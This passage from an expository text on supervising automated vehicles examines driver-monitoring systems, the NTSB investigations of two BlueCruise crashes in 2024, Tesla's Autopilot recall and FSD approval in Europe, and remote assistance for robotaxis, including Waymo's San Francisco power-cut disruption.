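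An assessor can still settle much of the dispute for a particular car by checking whether it would remain acceptably safe if the driver never responded. If it would, the driver is there mainly to keep the car from getting stranded, and the evidence about slow takeovers matters much less. A system that works only in traffic jams could plausibly pass this test. One that drives at 130 km/h could pass only if it reliably reaches the hard shoulder, even after a sensor or computer fails. If a car fails the test, it depends on the driver for safety, and the manufacturer should have to show that even the slowest drivers respond in time.

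## Checking that the human is paying attention

Partial automation (Level 2) requires the driver to watch the road throughout, but a car that steers itself well gives the driver little reason to keep watching. Manufacturers therefore fit a driver monitoring system, in which the machine observes the human. The system has its own control loop, in which a sensor measures the driver, software assesses whether the driver is attentive, and an alert prompts an inattentive driver to return their attention to the road.

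Monitoring the driver's attention is harder than keeping the car in its lane, because no sensor can measure attention the way radar measures distance. The system has to estimate it from the driver's hands and eyes, and both can be in the right place while the driver thinks about something else.

### What hands and eyes reveal

A steering-torque sensor measures how hard the driver is turning the wheel. The check is based on the assumption that a driver holding the wheel will keep pushing slightly against the lane centring. The version of Ford's BlueCruise that requires hands on the wheel shows a visual alert after 15 seconds without this force.

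The steering-wheel sensor may alert a driver who is watching the road with a light hand on the wheel, but not one who is reading a phone while leaning on the wheel. In 2018 NHTSA ordered a company to stop selling a weight that owners clipped to a Tesla's steering wheel to imitate a hand. Drivers who aren't trying to fool the sensor can also apply very little force. In a fatal Tesla crash at Williston, Florida, in 2016, Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip and had detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds, according to the NTSB.

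A camera that films the driver's face gives better evidence. Software estimates where the head and eyes are pointing and assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, the centre screen or the footwell. Ford's software classes the driver as attentive only when the gaze is on the windscreen.

But the direction a camera measures is only a rough guide to what a driver sees. The NTSB gives the Ford camera's maximum error as 4.1 degrees. That error amounts to less than 7 centimetres at the bottom of the windscreen, but more than 4 metres at a vehicle 60 metres ahead, which is wider than a lane. The camera can therefore show that a driver is facing the road, but not that the driver is looking at a stopped vehicle ahead.

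Even a camera that tracked drivers' eyes perfectly would miss those who look at a hazard and do nothing. In 2018 Trent Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track until it failed to avoid an obstacle. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road, yet 21 of them crashed while looking at the obstacle. Many had trusted the car to avoid it.

Ford's camera does not check for drowsiness or drunkenness. A separate Ford feature estimates drowsiness from variations in the driver's steering, so it does not work when the car is steering itself.

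### San Antonio, 24 February 2024

At 9:48 pm a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling east on Interstate 10 in hands-free BlueCruise mode at about 75 mph (120 km/h). Its 44-year-old driver had left a friend's home half an hour earlier and was following directions on the centre screen to a charging station. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the middle lane. The road was straight, dry and lit, and the Honda was in view for 1,300 feet (396 metres), or about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed.

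Another driver came upon the Honda first and changed lanes to avoid it. The Ford hit it without braking or swerving, killing the Honda's driver. Nobody knows why he had stopped, but his blood alcohol was about four times the level at which Texas presumes a driver is drunk.

The Ford's records give an unusually close view of a supervisor who was out of the loop:

| Time before impact | What the car recorded |
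|---|---|
| 29 s | Alert with sound and a visual message, after at least 5 s of looking away |
| 8 s | The same alert, again after at least 5 s of looking away |
| Last 5 s | Centre screen 1.4 s, road 0.4 s, screen 1.6 s, road 0.4 s, screen 1.0 s, road 0.2 s |

The driver had looked at the road for 1 second of the last 5 before the crash, in three glances. The NTSB calculated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. Throughout the last 5 seconds, the monitoring system classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. Afterward, he told the police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." He also told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention.

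Glances this short are of little use on a quiet road. The NTSB cites a 2022 laboratory study in which people watched very brief clips of traffic. When only 1% of the clips contained a hazard, viewers missed 57% of the hazards, even though these were sudden and obvious. A stopped car is even harder to recognize as a hazard, because the driver has to notice that its image is growing, which takes time.

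### A timer that any glance can reset

A timer started when the driver looked away and triggered an alert at 5 seconds. Any forward glance of at least 0.2 seconds reset it to zero, so the software classified him as attentive.

Suppose a driver looks at a film for 4.8 seconds, glances at the road for 0.2 seconds, and repeats this for an hour. The timer never reaches 5 seconds, so the driver gets no alert despite looking away 96% of the time. At 72 mph (116 km/h), the car covers about 155 metres during each look at the film.

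Shortening the timer would stop that driver but not the one in San Antonio, whose last three looks at the screen each lasted 1.6 seconds or less. NHTSA's guidelines for in-car screens accept single glances of up to 2 seconds. The danger came from how many times he looked at the screen and how little he saw in between.

Alternatively, the monitoring system can add up the driver's glances away from the road. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, gives its top ratings only to cars that do this. The car must alert a driver who looks away for more than 3 seconds at once, or for a total of 10 seconds within any 30. Only a forward look of 2 seconds resets the count. The table applies both sets of rules to three repeated glance patterns, the middle one resembling the end of the San Antonio trip.

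| Repeated pattern | Time spent looking away | Ford's 5-second timer | Euro NCAP's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 s away, 0.2 s on the road | 96% | Never alerts | Alert after 3 s |
| 1.4 s away, 0.3 s on the road | 82% | Never alerts | Alert after about 12 s |
| 2.9 s away, 2 s on the road | 59% | Never alerts | Never alerts |

Under the stricter rules, a determined driver can still look away for 3 seconds in every 5, but the 2 full seconds spent looking at the road are long enough to notice that a car ahead isn't moving.

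An accumulated count of glances is most useful for deciding when to escalate. It would not have saved the Honda's driver if it had only triggered another chime. Unless the Ford driver had looked ahead for 2 full seconds between his two alerts, his total would have reached 10 seconds by the second alert, 8 seconds before impact. He got an alert then anyway, but BlueCruise treated it as a first offence, like the one 21 seconds earlier. If the car had instead begun to slow gently, by 2 metres per second every second, it would have hit the Honda at about 15 mph (25 km/h).

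However, a timer cannot ensure that a driver looks up in time for a particular hazard. If the first alert comes after 5 seconds of looking away, a driver travelling at 20 metres per second who looks away 100 metres before a stopped vehicle gets the alert at the moment of impact. Monitoring can only reduce how often drivers are looking away when a hazard appears.

### Philadelphia, 3 March 2024

Eight days later, at 3:16 am, another Mach-E in hands-free mode was travelling at about 72 mph through roadworks on Interstate 95, where the limit was 45 mph (72 km/h). A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius, killing the drivers of both stopped cars. The Prius driver had been standing beside the Elantra, and the impact threw him over the central barrier into oncoming traffic.

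The Ford's 23-year-old driver had switched on hands-free mode less than a minute and a half before the crash. She received one alert for looking away, 26 seconds before impact. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment, and she also tested positive for cannabis. The Ford's combined sensors detected the Elantra only 0.4 seconds before impact.

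For the last 5 seconds before impact, the monitoring system recorded that the driver was looking through the windscreen and rated her as attentive with high confidence. But an image its camera saved 2 seconds before impact shows her forearms on the steering wheel and, at the upper edge of the image, her left hand holding the bottom of a dark object that looks like a phone.

Investigators tested whether the system would fail to detect that a driver was looking at a phone in that position. In November 2024 they sat a man of similar height in an identical car at a Ford site, matched his posture to the picture, and had him look at a series of markers while they watched the software's output. When he looked at the top of the steering wheel with no phone there, the system classified his gaze as directed at the instruments, which counts as looking away, but when he held a phone there and looked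 at it, the classification was the windscreen, whichever way up he held it. The camera sits on the steering column and points up at the driver's face, so it cannot see what is between the top of the wheel and the road.

Investigators never examined the driver's own phone, and her call records show no call or text at the time, so her use of it is probable but unconfirmed. The test shows that BlueCruise would have allowed it. The position is also an obvious choice for anyone who has learned that looking down sets off a chime. A camera mounted higher, near the mirror, could see the phone directly, and Euro NCAP now requires cars to detect phones held at the top of the wheel.

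### Causes and recommendations

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, which stemmed from overreliance on the automation. It listed the Honda's position and the car's inability to detect the Honda as contributing factors. In the Philadelphia crash, it attributed the probable cause to the driver's impairment and her probable phone use, which it linked to overreliance on the automation and misuse of it. Her speed contributed, as did Ford's failure to tie BlueCruise to the car's speed-limit system, which drivers could leave off or set to allow 20 mph above the limit.

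Neither statement of cause mentions the driver monitoring system, although the findings for both crashes include criticism of it. The omission is defensible for the Philadelphia crash, where the driver was drunk and might have hit the Elantra even with her eyes on the road. It is less defensible for San Antonio, because the driver was sober and experienced, and his car was measuring his gaze and classified him as attentive until he hit the Honda.

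The recommendations put more of the burden on the design. The NTSB asked NHTSA to require monitoring in all new Level 2 cars that

- warns about short glances that add up over a longer period,
- distinguishes looking at the road from looking at an object held in front of it, and
- times its alerts, which should use more than one channel, to keep eyes off the road as briefly as possible.

It asked Ford to make the same changes in its new cars and to stop BlueCruise from speeding excessively. It also repeated an earlier request that all new cars detect drunk drivers, and asked for better crash records.

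The NTSB also wants cars designed to keep drivers engaged, so that less depends on detecting when they stop paying attention. It cites research on lane centring that yields to a light push on the wheel. Drivers can feel that such a system holds the middle of the lane less exactly, so they stay more involved. The idea resembles haptic shared control and also requires hands on the wheel, so it wouldn't work with hands-free driving, BlueCruise's main selling point.

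### Escalation and lockout

An alert that the driver can ignore indefinitely is only advice, so most systems become more insistent and finally act. BlueCruise goes through these steps when the driver keeps looking away:

1. At 5 seconds, a visual message appears, with a chime unless the driver is already looking at the instruments.
2. A driver who was looking at the instruments and has not looked up gets the chime 3 seconds later.
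3. The sound becomes continuous, and the car adds a vibration or similar signal.
4. The car brakes to 10 km/h (6 mph), or to a standstill if it can't see the lane markings.

UN Regulation 171, which has covered Level 2 systems in Europe and many other countries since September 2024, requires a similar sequence. The car must ask the driver to look back at the road after at most 5 seconds of looking away, and make the request more insistent about 3 seconds later. If that fails, it must tell the driver to take over the steering. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car must treat the driver as unavailable and bring itself to a stop. After prolonged inattention, the driver cannot switch the system back on for the rest of the trip.

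The first interval is generous compared with the limit for distraction warnings, which EU law has separately required in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. Those warnings must sound after 3.5 seconds if the driver looks down while travelling faster than 50 km/h (31 mph). People supervise a machine less attentively than they drive, so it is hard to see why the limit for supervising should be looser.

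An alert interrupts one lapse, whereas a lockout gives the driver a reason to avoid the next one by taking away something they want. But a lockout also hands the driving to someone who has just shown that they aren't paying attention, so the car should keep its emergency braking on and impose the lockout only once the driver has clearly taken the wheel. A tired driver may be more dangerous without lane centring than with it, which is a reason to combine a lockout with a strong suggestion to stop and rest.

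The United States has no equivalent rule. When IIHS began rating these safeguards in March 2024, 11 of the 14 systems it tested got the lowest grade. Its testers hold up a phone-sized object and hang weights on the steering wheel to check whether the system detects that the driver is distracted or has let go of the wheel.

### Whether alerts change behaviour

Drivers do respond to alerts, but partly by learning what input the sensor needs. Alexandra Mueller and colleagues at IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent Teslas to 14 people for a month. The drivers covered about 12,000 miles (19,000 km) with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 alerts, or one every 3.2 miles. About half the alerts came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it hard enough for the torque sensor to detect.

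In *Finding Windows of Opportunity*, the number of alerts that escalated fell by 64% after the first week. Escalation worked in the sense that drivers learned to react before the louder stages, but they could satisfy the sensor by nudging the wheel, then look away again until the next reminder. The study covered only 14 people and a system that relied on steering torque. Drivers might learn better habits with a good camera, though one driver in Philadelphia probably learned from a camera where she could hold her phone.

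People also become less attentive as they get used to a system. In 2021 Ian Reagan and colleagues at IIHS followed drivers for a month in a Volvo that combined lane centring with adaptive cruise control. By the end, the drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. They were also 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove without the system. The NTSB cites later work by the same group in which drivers used their phones and did similar activities considerably more with a newer system that steered for longer without interruption than with the manufacturer's earlier one. Vigilance research would predict that drivers supervise less well as the automation improves.

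Drivers' attention also depends on what they believe about the car. In another IIHS survey the NTSB cites, the share of owners who were comfortable treating their Level 2 system as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%, depending on the manufacturer. More comfortable owners also reported doing more things other than driving. Such a wide range among cars with the same legal status suggests that names, advertising and design influence attention before any alert sounds.

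These studies support using alerts to shorten individual lapses in attention, but they give little reason to believe that alerts make a bored supervisor attentive. An assessor should ask for gaze data from ordinary owners after months of use, because results from the first week will look better than later ones.

### The Autopilot recall

Tesla has had the longest argument with regulators about how to check that drivers are paying attention. Its early cars checked only for torque on the steering wheel, although later ones also have a camera that watches the driver. After a two-year investigation, NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's controls were not enough to prevent misuse. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in the United States, nearly all it had sold there. It did not accept the agency's analysis but agreed to change the software.

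The update, sent to cars wirelessly, made the visual alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers switched on Autosteer, and suspended Autosteer for a week if a driver repeatedly failed to respond. Testers at the magazine Consumer Reports found that they could still use Autosteer with the cabin camera covered.

When NHTSA closed the original investigation in April 2024, it reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a part. It opened a second investigation the same day into whether the recall had worked. Cars with the update had continued to crash, and owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it, so the drivers who most needed that safeguard could go without it.

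Tesla defends the system by saying that its cars crash less with it on. Its safety reports give several million miles between crashes with Autopilot in use, against roughly 700,000 for the average American driver. But the comparison favours Tesla, because people use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer for everyone, and Tesla's cars are newer than average. Tesla has also moved towards looser monitoring. In December 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the latest US version of Full Self-Driving (Supervised) would let drivers text, depending on the traffic around them.

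Monitoring is even harder to regulate when owners add the automation themselves. Comma.ai, which became the subject of an inquiry in September 2026, sells a device that gives many cars lane centring and adaptive cruise control. The device monitors the driver with its own camera, but its software is open source, so anyone with the skill can alter the monitoring, though the company tells developers not to weaken it. A regulator that approved the original car never assessed the added automation or the camera.

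### Europe's dispute over Tesla's system

On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for use in the Netherlands under an exemption for technology that does not fit the EU's common rules. Those rules already allow hands-free driving on motorways, as the Finnish regulator Traficom points out, but the system also works hands-free in towns and on rural roads and starts manoeuvres by itself. The driver remains legally responsible.

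The case for approving FSD Supervised relies heavily on driver monitoring. The car tracks the driver's eyes and judges whether the hands are free to take the wheel. A persistently inattentive driver gets a series of signals and then a temporary lockout, which RDW says makes reading a newspaper impossible. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes 18 months of assessment, with more than 3,000 hours of RDW's own tests on tracks and public roads, and data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe. RDW checked Tesla's figures and statistical analysis itself, and it now requires monthly safety reports instead of the usual annual ones.

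RDW concludes that strict monitoring makes the system "at least as safe" as other driver assistance systems, though its earlier explanation had called the system safer. It adds that nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands since approval "without any relevant incidents".

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), an umbrella group of road-safety organizations, wants governments to wait. Its *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) argues that drivers supervise worse as a system appears more capable, and that monitoring can reduce this effect but not eliminate it. It cites two open NHTSA investigations of the American version, one into cars that ran red lights and another into failures to warn drivers when the cameras can't see properly. ETSC's *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) asks how the system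 responds to a driver who is holding a phone, how hands-off driving affects reaction times, and how RDW assessed overreliance over weeks and months of use. ETSC's letter to ministers (2026) adds that Europe has no independent body like the NTSB to investigate when something goes wrong.

According to electrive's *EU approval for Tesla FSD remains uncertain* (2026), regulators in Sweden, Finland, Denmark and Norway questioned Tesla FSD's name, its tendency to exceed speed limits and its performance on icy roads. Tesla has since renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

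RDW's testing rebuts the charge that it merely took Tesla's word, and its monthly reports are a safeguard. Its road figures are much weaker evidence. The 40,000 cars drove 24 million kilometres, or about 600 kilometres each, which is too little for many owners to have grown careless. There are roughly 5 deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres on Dutch roads, so even an average set of cars would probably have had no fatal crash over 24 million kilometres. RDW also doesn't define which incidents count as "relevant".

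ETSC's demand for proof that monitoring works over months is reasonable, but refusing all use would make it impossible to collect that proof in Europe. It can now come from cars in the Netherlands. RDW could publish how many attention alerts and lockouts occur per 1,000 kilometres, and whether those rates rise as owners gain experience, without revealing how Tesla's software works. Other countries could reasonably wait for those numbers.

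Many countries have recognized the Dutch approval without waiting for an EU-wide decision. Lithuania was the first, followed by Estonia, according to ETSC's *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking* (2026). The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reports that nearly a dozen countries had followed the Dutch lead by late November, the most populous being Italy. EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population. The responsible committee held no vote at two earlier meetings and has moved its next meeting from 1 to 15 December 2026.

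France, which has about 15% of the EU's population, will vote to authorise Tesla's assisted driving technology at EU level, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). Jakobi (2026) reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the European Commission has confirmed that Tesla must first make further safety changes. The committee had not voted as of 5 December.

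## Supervising machines from a distance

Robotaxis, driverless trucks and many mining machines have no operator on board, so people help them over a radio link, usually from an office. The link limits what the helper can perceive and how quickly they can act, and it sometimes fails.

### Driving, assisting and monitoring

People use "teleoperation" for three different jobs. They differ most when the link drops.

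| Job | What the person does | What the machine does | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote driving | Steers, accelerates and brakes | Carries out the commands | Nobody is driving until software on board stops the vehicle or takes over |
| Remote assistance | Answers a question or proposes a path | Drives, and decides whether to use the advice | The machine keeps control, but may have to stop if it can't go on without an answer |
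| Remote monitoring | Watches for alerts, and can only stop or restart the machine | Does everything else | The machine keeps control, but nobody can stop it from afar, so it should stop itself |

The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the state's 2026 rules for testing driverless vehicles, distinguishes remote drivers from remote assistants. A remote driver performs some or all of the driving in real time. A remote assistant gives the vehicle information, advice or a new goal, but does not drive.

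That distinction determines who steers, but control also depends on what the vehicle does while it waits for an answer. If it keeps driving without one, the assistant's help is optional. If it stays put until the assistant approves a move, the assistant is in the loop, regardless of the job title.

Seven American developers described how they supervise their autonomous vehicles remotely in letters to Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, wrote that if a truck's request goes unanswered, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's cars can keep driving until they find somewhere to pull over, and Motional's and Nuro's bring themselves to a safe state. Six of the seven developers said that their remote staff cannot drive the vehicles.

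Tesla's remote staff can drive a car directly as a last resort. According to Tesla's letter, an operator may take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph (3 km/h) or less, and may then drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Waymo has a tool that comes close to direct control. It lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move from a fast lane onto the shoulder at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles. As of February, nobody had used it outside training.

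### What distance takes away

A driver in the car feels it brake, hears a siren or a skidding tyre, and judges speed partly from the scenery passing at the edges of their view. A remote driver has only what the cameras and microphones capture. A narrow picture removes most of that sense of speed, and a flat one makes distances harder to judge. Without feeling the car move, a remote driver may not notice that the wheels have lost their grip until the picture starts to slide.

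The picture also takes time to reach the operator, and the operator's command takes time to get back to the machine. If the two delays add up to 300 milliseconds, a car at 50 km/h travels about 4 metres in that time.

In an emergency, braking 4 metres later can cause a collision. A car at 50 km/h that slows by 8 metres per second every second needs 12 metres to stop. If a driver on board would stop just short of a pedestrian, a remote driver with the same reactions would start braking 4 metres later and hit the pedestrian at about 29 km/h.

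Delay also causes operators to oversteer. An operator who sees the car drifting left steers right, sees no change yet, and steers too far. In 1963 Sheridan and William Ferrell studied people working a remote manipulator arm with delays of up to about three seconds. The operators coped by moving a little, waiting to see the result, and moving again. This works because the arm stays still while they wait. A car in traffic keeps moving, so a remote driver can use the same strategy only at very low speed.

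Much shorter delays also impair performance. In 1993 Scott MacKenzie and Colin Ware had people move a cursor to a target on a screen. With a delay of 225 milliseconds, people took 64% longer than with almost none and made about three times as many errors. In 2019 Stefan Neumeier and colleagues put 28 people in a driving simulator and found that their driving deteriorated at a delay of about 300 milliseconds, although varying the delay did not consistently make it worse.

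*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the seven letters, cites the simulator experiment as evidence that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. A simulator cannot quite show that, but the warning is sensible. Average one-way delays ranged from about 100 milliseconds at May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, to 300 milliseconds for data leaving Motional's vehicles. May Mobility's longest delay was 500 milliseconds. Tesla gave no figure, which is a serious omission because it is the only company whose staff may steer. Its speed limit reduces the risk, because a car at 10 mph travels only 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds.

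These delays matter much less for remote assistance, because an agent takes seconds to study the scene and reply. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. The extra tenth of a second hardly changes how old the advice is when it arrives, though Markey's office treats the difference as a danger. The vehicle has to check the advice against the current scene wherever the agent is.

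Emergency braking has to stay on board because a surprised person needs about 1.5 seconds to react, even if the link adds no delay, and the link can fail at any moment. Waymo wrote to Senator Markey that its cars' requests for help are not designed for real-time collision avoidance, which it leaves to the car.

### What the vehicle cannot check

All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would reject dangerous advice. This is plausible when the advice is a proposed path. If an assistant suggests driving round a parked lorry and a cyclist appears in the gap, the car can detect the cyclist with its own sensors and wait.

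The vehicle's ability to reject a remote assistant's answer is a much less plausible safeguard when the question is factual. Markey's office cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The car's path could have been clear, in which case a collision check would not have caught the mistake. When the software requests help because it cannot confidently identify something, it has little basis for rejecting the answer. The vehicle will then act on the assistant's error, so a second assistant or a cautious default would be a better safeguard than the vehicle's veto.

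Markey's office also objects that about half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and need only a Philippine driving licence. Someone who learned to drive outside the United States may well not know the American rules for driving near a school bus, but a licence is a crude test of that knowledge. Waymo says it trains overseas staff in the road rules where its cars operate and certifies agents separately for each type of request, which is a more relevant test if the examination is good. It reserves collisions and other complex events for a team based in the United States.

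### How many vehicles one person can help

Suppose that each of 40 vehicles needs one minute of help an hour. Together they need 40 minutes, so one operator is busy two-thirds of the time. That sounds comfortable, but requests don't arrive evenly. If they come at random and vary in length, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before the operator responds:

average wait = *u* / (1 − *u*) × average length of a request

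where *u* is the share of the time that the operator is busy.

| Vehicles | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 67% | 2 minutes |
| 48 | 80% | 4 minutes |
| 54 | 90% | 9 minutes |
| 57 | 95% | 19 minutes |

The formula overestimates the longest waits for a fleet this small, because a vehicle that is already waiting sends no new requests. After correcting for this, the average wait would be about 1.5 minutes with 40 vehicles and about 4 minutes with 57. The wait still nearly triples when the fleet grows by less than half.

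Experiments point to a similar limit. In the early 2000s Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and colleagues proposed a measure called fan-out, the number of robots that one person can run:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the person then needs to deal with it. If a vehicle runs for 59 minutes and then needs help for one, fan-out, the number of such vehicles one operator can supervise, is at most 60. Reaching 60 requires that the operator never rests and that no two vehicles need help at once.

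Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain tested how far below the ceiling operators have to stay. In a 2007 experiment, 42 US Navy personnel redirected 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. With 16, their performance and situational awareness fell significantly. The results suggested that performance starts to suffer when people are busy more than about 70% of the time. If each vehicle needs a minute of attention an hour, that limits an operator to about 42 vehicles.

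One person can supervise many more machines by commanding them in groups instead of individually. In military field trials that Julie Adams and colleagues reported in 2023, one person directed a swarm of more than 100 drones and ground robots by assigning missions to groups of them. The commander's estimated workload often passed the threshold for overload, though usually for only minutes at a time. A robotaxi company can't use this method directly, because its cars have different passengers, destinations and problems.

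All these figures also assume that the machine asks for help. An operator who has to notice trouble without an alert must divide their attention among all the vehicles, and vigilance research gives little reason to expect them to monitor 40 at once.

### What the robotaxi companies have disclosed

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per assistant, which is close to the example by coincidence. Waymo has not published how often its cars request help. It told Markey that its ratio of operators to vehicles was confidential, and that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before anyone replies.

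If all 3,000 cars were on the road, 70 assistants working without a break could give each car at most 84 seconds of attention an hour. Human Progress correctly concludes that these are not remote-controlled cars. The help can still be important, since a car may need only five seconds of it to decide whether to enter a junction. Human Progress adds that China long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles and has since relaxed the rule.

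None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often its staff intervene. Motional came closest, reporting that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 but only about 6% by 2026, as its software improved. Those percentages don't show how many interactions there were. The companies fear that disclosing their intervention rates would help competitors, but a regulator could collect them in confidence. Without those rates, nobody outside a company can judge whether it employs enough people.

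The staffing figures also go out of date quickly. Waymo had 4,488 vehicles by late November 2026, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo recalled all of them because its vehicles had driven into closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. A remote assistant might have helped in both cases if the car had detected the problem and alerted one.

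### The San Francisco power cut

A large pool of assistants handles random demand well. If 70 assistants served 2,800 vehicles that each needed one minute of help an hour, each assistant would be busy two-thirds of the time, yet fewer than 1 request in 1,000 would have to wait. But this holds only if the vehicles need help at different times for unrelated reasons.

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and they wait for the reply. Waymo (2026), in a filing to the state's utilities commission, gives this sequence:

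1. From about noon, cars detected dark signals and crossed them without notable trouble.
2. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above their usual volume and replies slowed. Some cars stood waiting at junctions.
3. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and began parking cars or calling them back to their depots.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96% of these ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo notes that ordinary congestion caused some of the stops. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day.

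The pool of assistants could run out if cars needed help often. If all 829 cars were driving at once and each needed a one-minute confirmation every ten minutes, the fleet would need roughly 83 assistants working without a break. Waymo reported about 70 on duty worldwide two months later. If each car needed only one minute of help an hour, the fleet would need about 14.

The disruption affected more than passengers. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's police, fire and emergency departments, lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another held up a city transit vehicle for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The hotline was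 the backup for cars that remote assistance had failed to move, but it became overloaded at the same time as remote assistance. The county transportation authority (SFCTA) reports that Waymo apologized at a city hearing and attributed both delays to the surge in requests.

The city accepts that it can't fully separate the cars' effects from those of the power cut. Still, Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. The distinction is useful, but the software also contributed, because engineers had programmed the cars to wait for consent. That rule is cautious for one car at one dark junction, but when hundreds of cars followed it and too few staff were available to respond, the cars blocked streets. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, adds that some robotaxis were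 blocking others, and an assistant who deals with each car separately may not see which one has to move first.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dead traffic signals, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that its cars ask less often. These changes should help in the next power cut but would do little in an earthquake that raised a different question on every street. A more general defence is to reduce demand for remote help before a queue forms. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and puts fewer vehicles into service when necessary. On 20 December, Waymo suspended its service almost an hour after the surge began, when many of its cars were already stuck.

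### Rules on remote operation

In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings said the stoppages showed a need to regulate remote assistance. California finalized rules for it in April 2026, having started work on them well before the power cut. Companies must train and certify assistants for each type of request, and explain to the state how they set the number on duty. Remote drivers need a permit and must have held a licence for three years. Assistants and remote drivers must both be able to immobilize the vehicle. The company must continuously monitor the communication link and describe what the vehicle does if the link fails.

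Since July 2026, companies have also had to answer emergency services within 30 seconds and direct their cars away from an area within two minutes of an official request. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) notes that foreign driving licences count as valid, so remote staff may work abroad.

California sets no ratio of staff to vehicles, which seems right because the safe ratio depends on how often the vehicles need help. A limit on how long vehicles wait for help would be more useful, but the 30-second limit applies only to calls from the emergency services, so a company could meet it while its cars waited for help in the middle of junctions.

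Germany regulates remote supervision and remote driving separately. Its 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch the vehicle off remotely and approve manoeuvres that it proposes. The vehicle must not carry out a manoeuvre that would endanger people, and must put itself in a minimal risk state if the remote connection fails. An ordinance on remote driving has been in force since 1 December 2025. It runs for five years and covers trials on public roads, as the law firm CMS explains in *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*.

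Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a licensed operator responsible for detecting and dealing with problems when nobody in the vehicle is in charge. The government has planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. In 2023, the Law Commission of England and Wales advised against allowing remote drivers based abroad, because British police could not enforce the law against them. California, by contrast, accepts foreign licences. The Law Commission's position is more persuasive for people who steer than for people who answer questions.

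### Machines outside traffic

From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will require a "supervisory function" for autonomous mobile machinery, such as driverless loaders and warehouse vehicles. The regulation defines this as remote monitoring that need not be continuous. The supervisor receives information and alerts, but may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position. The design must allow these actions only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through cameras, and when its protective devices are working. The machine must not be able to operate unless the supervisory function is active.

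The last requirement is stricter than what the robotaxi companies do, since their cars may keep driving without a link while they look for a place to stop. The requirement suits a machine that can usually stop safely, such as a loader in a closed quarry.

The Regulation separately requires autonomous machines to work inside a guarded area, to carry devices that detect people and obstacles, or both, because a machine cannot alert the supervisor to a person it has failed to detect. It sets no limit on how many machines one person may supervise. An employer can estimate a workable number by considering what happens when the site's radio network fails and every machine stops at once. The supervisor then has to view each working area before restarting the machine in it. If each check takes two minutes, the last of 40 machines would stand idle for about 80 minutes.

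## Testing the human and machine together, and recording failures in use

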